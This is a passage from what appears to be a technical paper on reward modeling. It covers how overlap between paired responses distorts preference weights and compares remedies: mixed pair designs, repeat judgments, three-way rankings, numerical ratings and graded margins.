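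Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, recommend near-ties for a different reason. Their algorithms focus on pairs whose order is still uncertain and needed fewer labels than existing methods on real preference data. But they assume that preference rates depend only on the reward gap, whereas for close pairs with little noise, a few labels may be enough to detect even a small gap.

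Keeping overlap roughly constant would make the inflation nearly uniform, so it would do little harm to relative weights. This works much better at low overlap. The largest inflation factor is only 12 percent above the smallest when correlations range from 0 to 0.2, but 3.3 times the smallest when they range from 0.78 to 0.98. However, a developer who chooses low overlap gives up the efficiency of edits, and comparisons between a policy's own responses may overlap anyway.

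Using the same mix of close and distant pairs for every feature is more practical. Equally valuable features then get equal weights even without a divisor, and the developer has the data to estimate one. The mix alone does not correct the ratios between features of unequal value. If half of the pairs for each feature are edited, a feature worth 1 gets a weight of 1.99 and a feature worth 0.5 gets 1.39, a ratio of 1.4 instead of 2. The extra data needed is mainly distant pairs, about 330 per feature for the precision above.

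Having the same rater judge each pair twice requires twice as many judgments and measures only momentary noise. If all the noise were momentary, raters would repeat their choice 54 percent of the time on pairs where one response is preferred 64 percent of the time, and 93 percent of the time where it is preferred 96 percent of the time. If the noise consisted of lasting differences in taste, raters would always repeat their choice, and the data could not be used to detect cancellation. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had raters repeat comparisons but did not group the pairs by overlap. It tested its models only on pairs where people had called one response much better or worse than the other, because milder preferences were inconsistent. Such a filter could favour edited pairs with small but obvious improvements.

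Developers can estimate the correlations between noise differences from rankings of three responses, but judges must read and order a third response. Estimating a separate covariance for every pair would take thousands of rankings per prompt. A model in which correlation depends only on overlap has few unknowns, so developers could pool rankings from many prompts. Each ranking should include two overlapping responses and one unrelated response. Allowing ties adds almost no work and helps to estimate d, if judges apply the same threshold for ties to close and distant pairs.

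Numerical ratings avoid the need to convert preference rates to utility gaps. The average difference between the ratings of two responses estimates the gap directly, however correlated the noise is. If different people rate each response, reaching the precision above takes about 400 ratings. If the same people rate both, shared noise cancels, and 8 people are enough at a correlation of 0.96. This calculation assumes a fine scale on which equal steps represent equal amounts of value. Someone who is certain that a small correction helps may instead rate the new version "much better", which would bring the distortion back.

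Results with graded preferences are mixed. Xie and colleagues added margins to the Bradley-Terry loss in two ways. Average accuracy changed from 72.3 percent to 71.2 and 72.5 with one base model, and from 75.2 to 74.2 and 74.8 with another. Khorasani and colleagues found that fixed margins beat ordinary DPO on 54.8 percent of prompts with their larger model. Neither study checked whether annotators' grades reflect how large an improvement is or how easy it is to see. A developer would need to know this before using the grades to correct for overlap.
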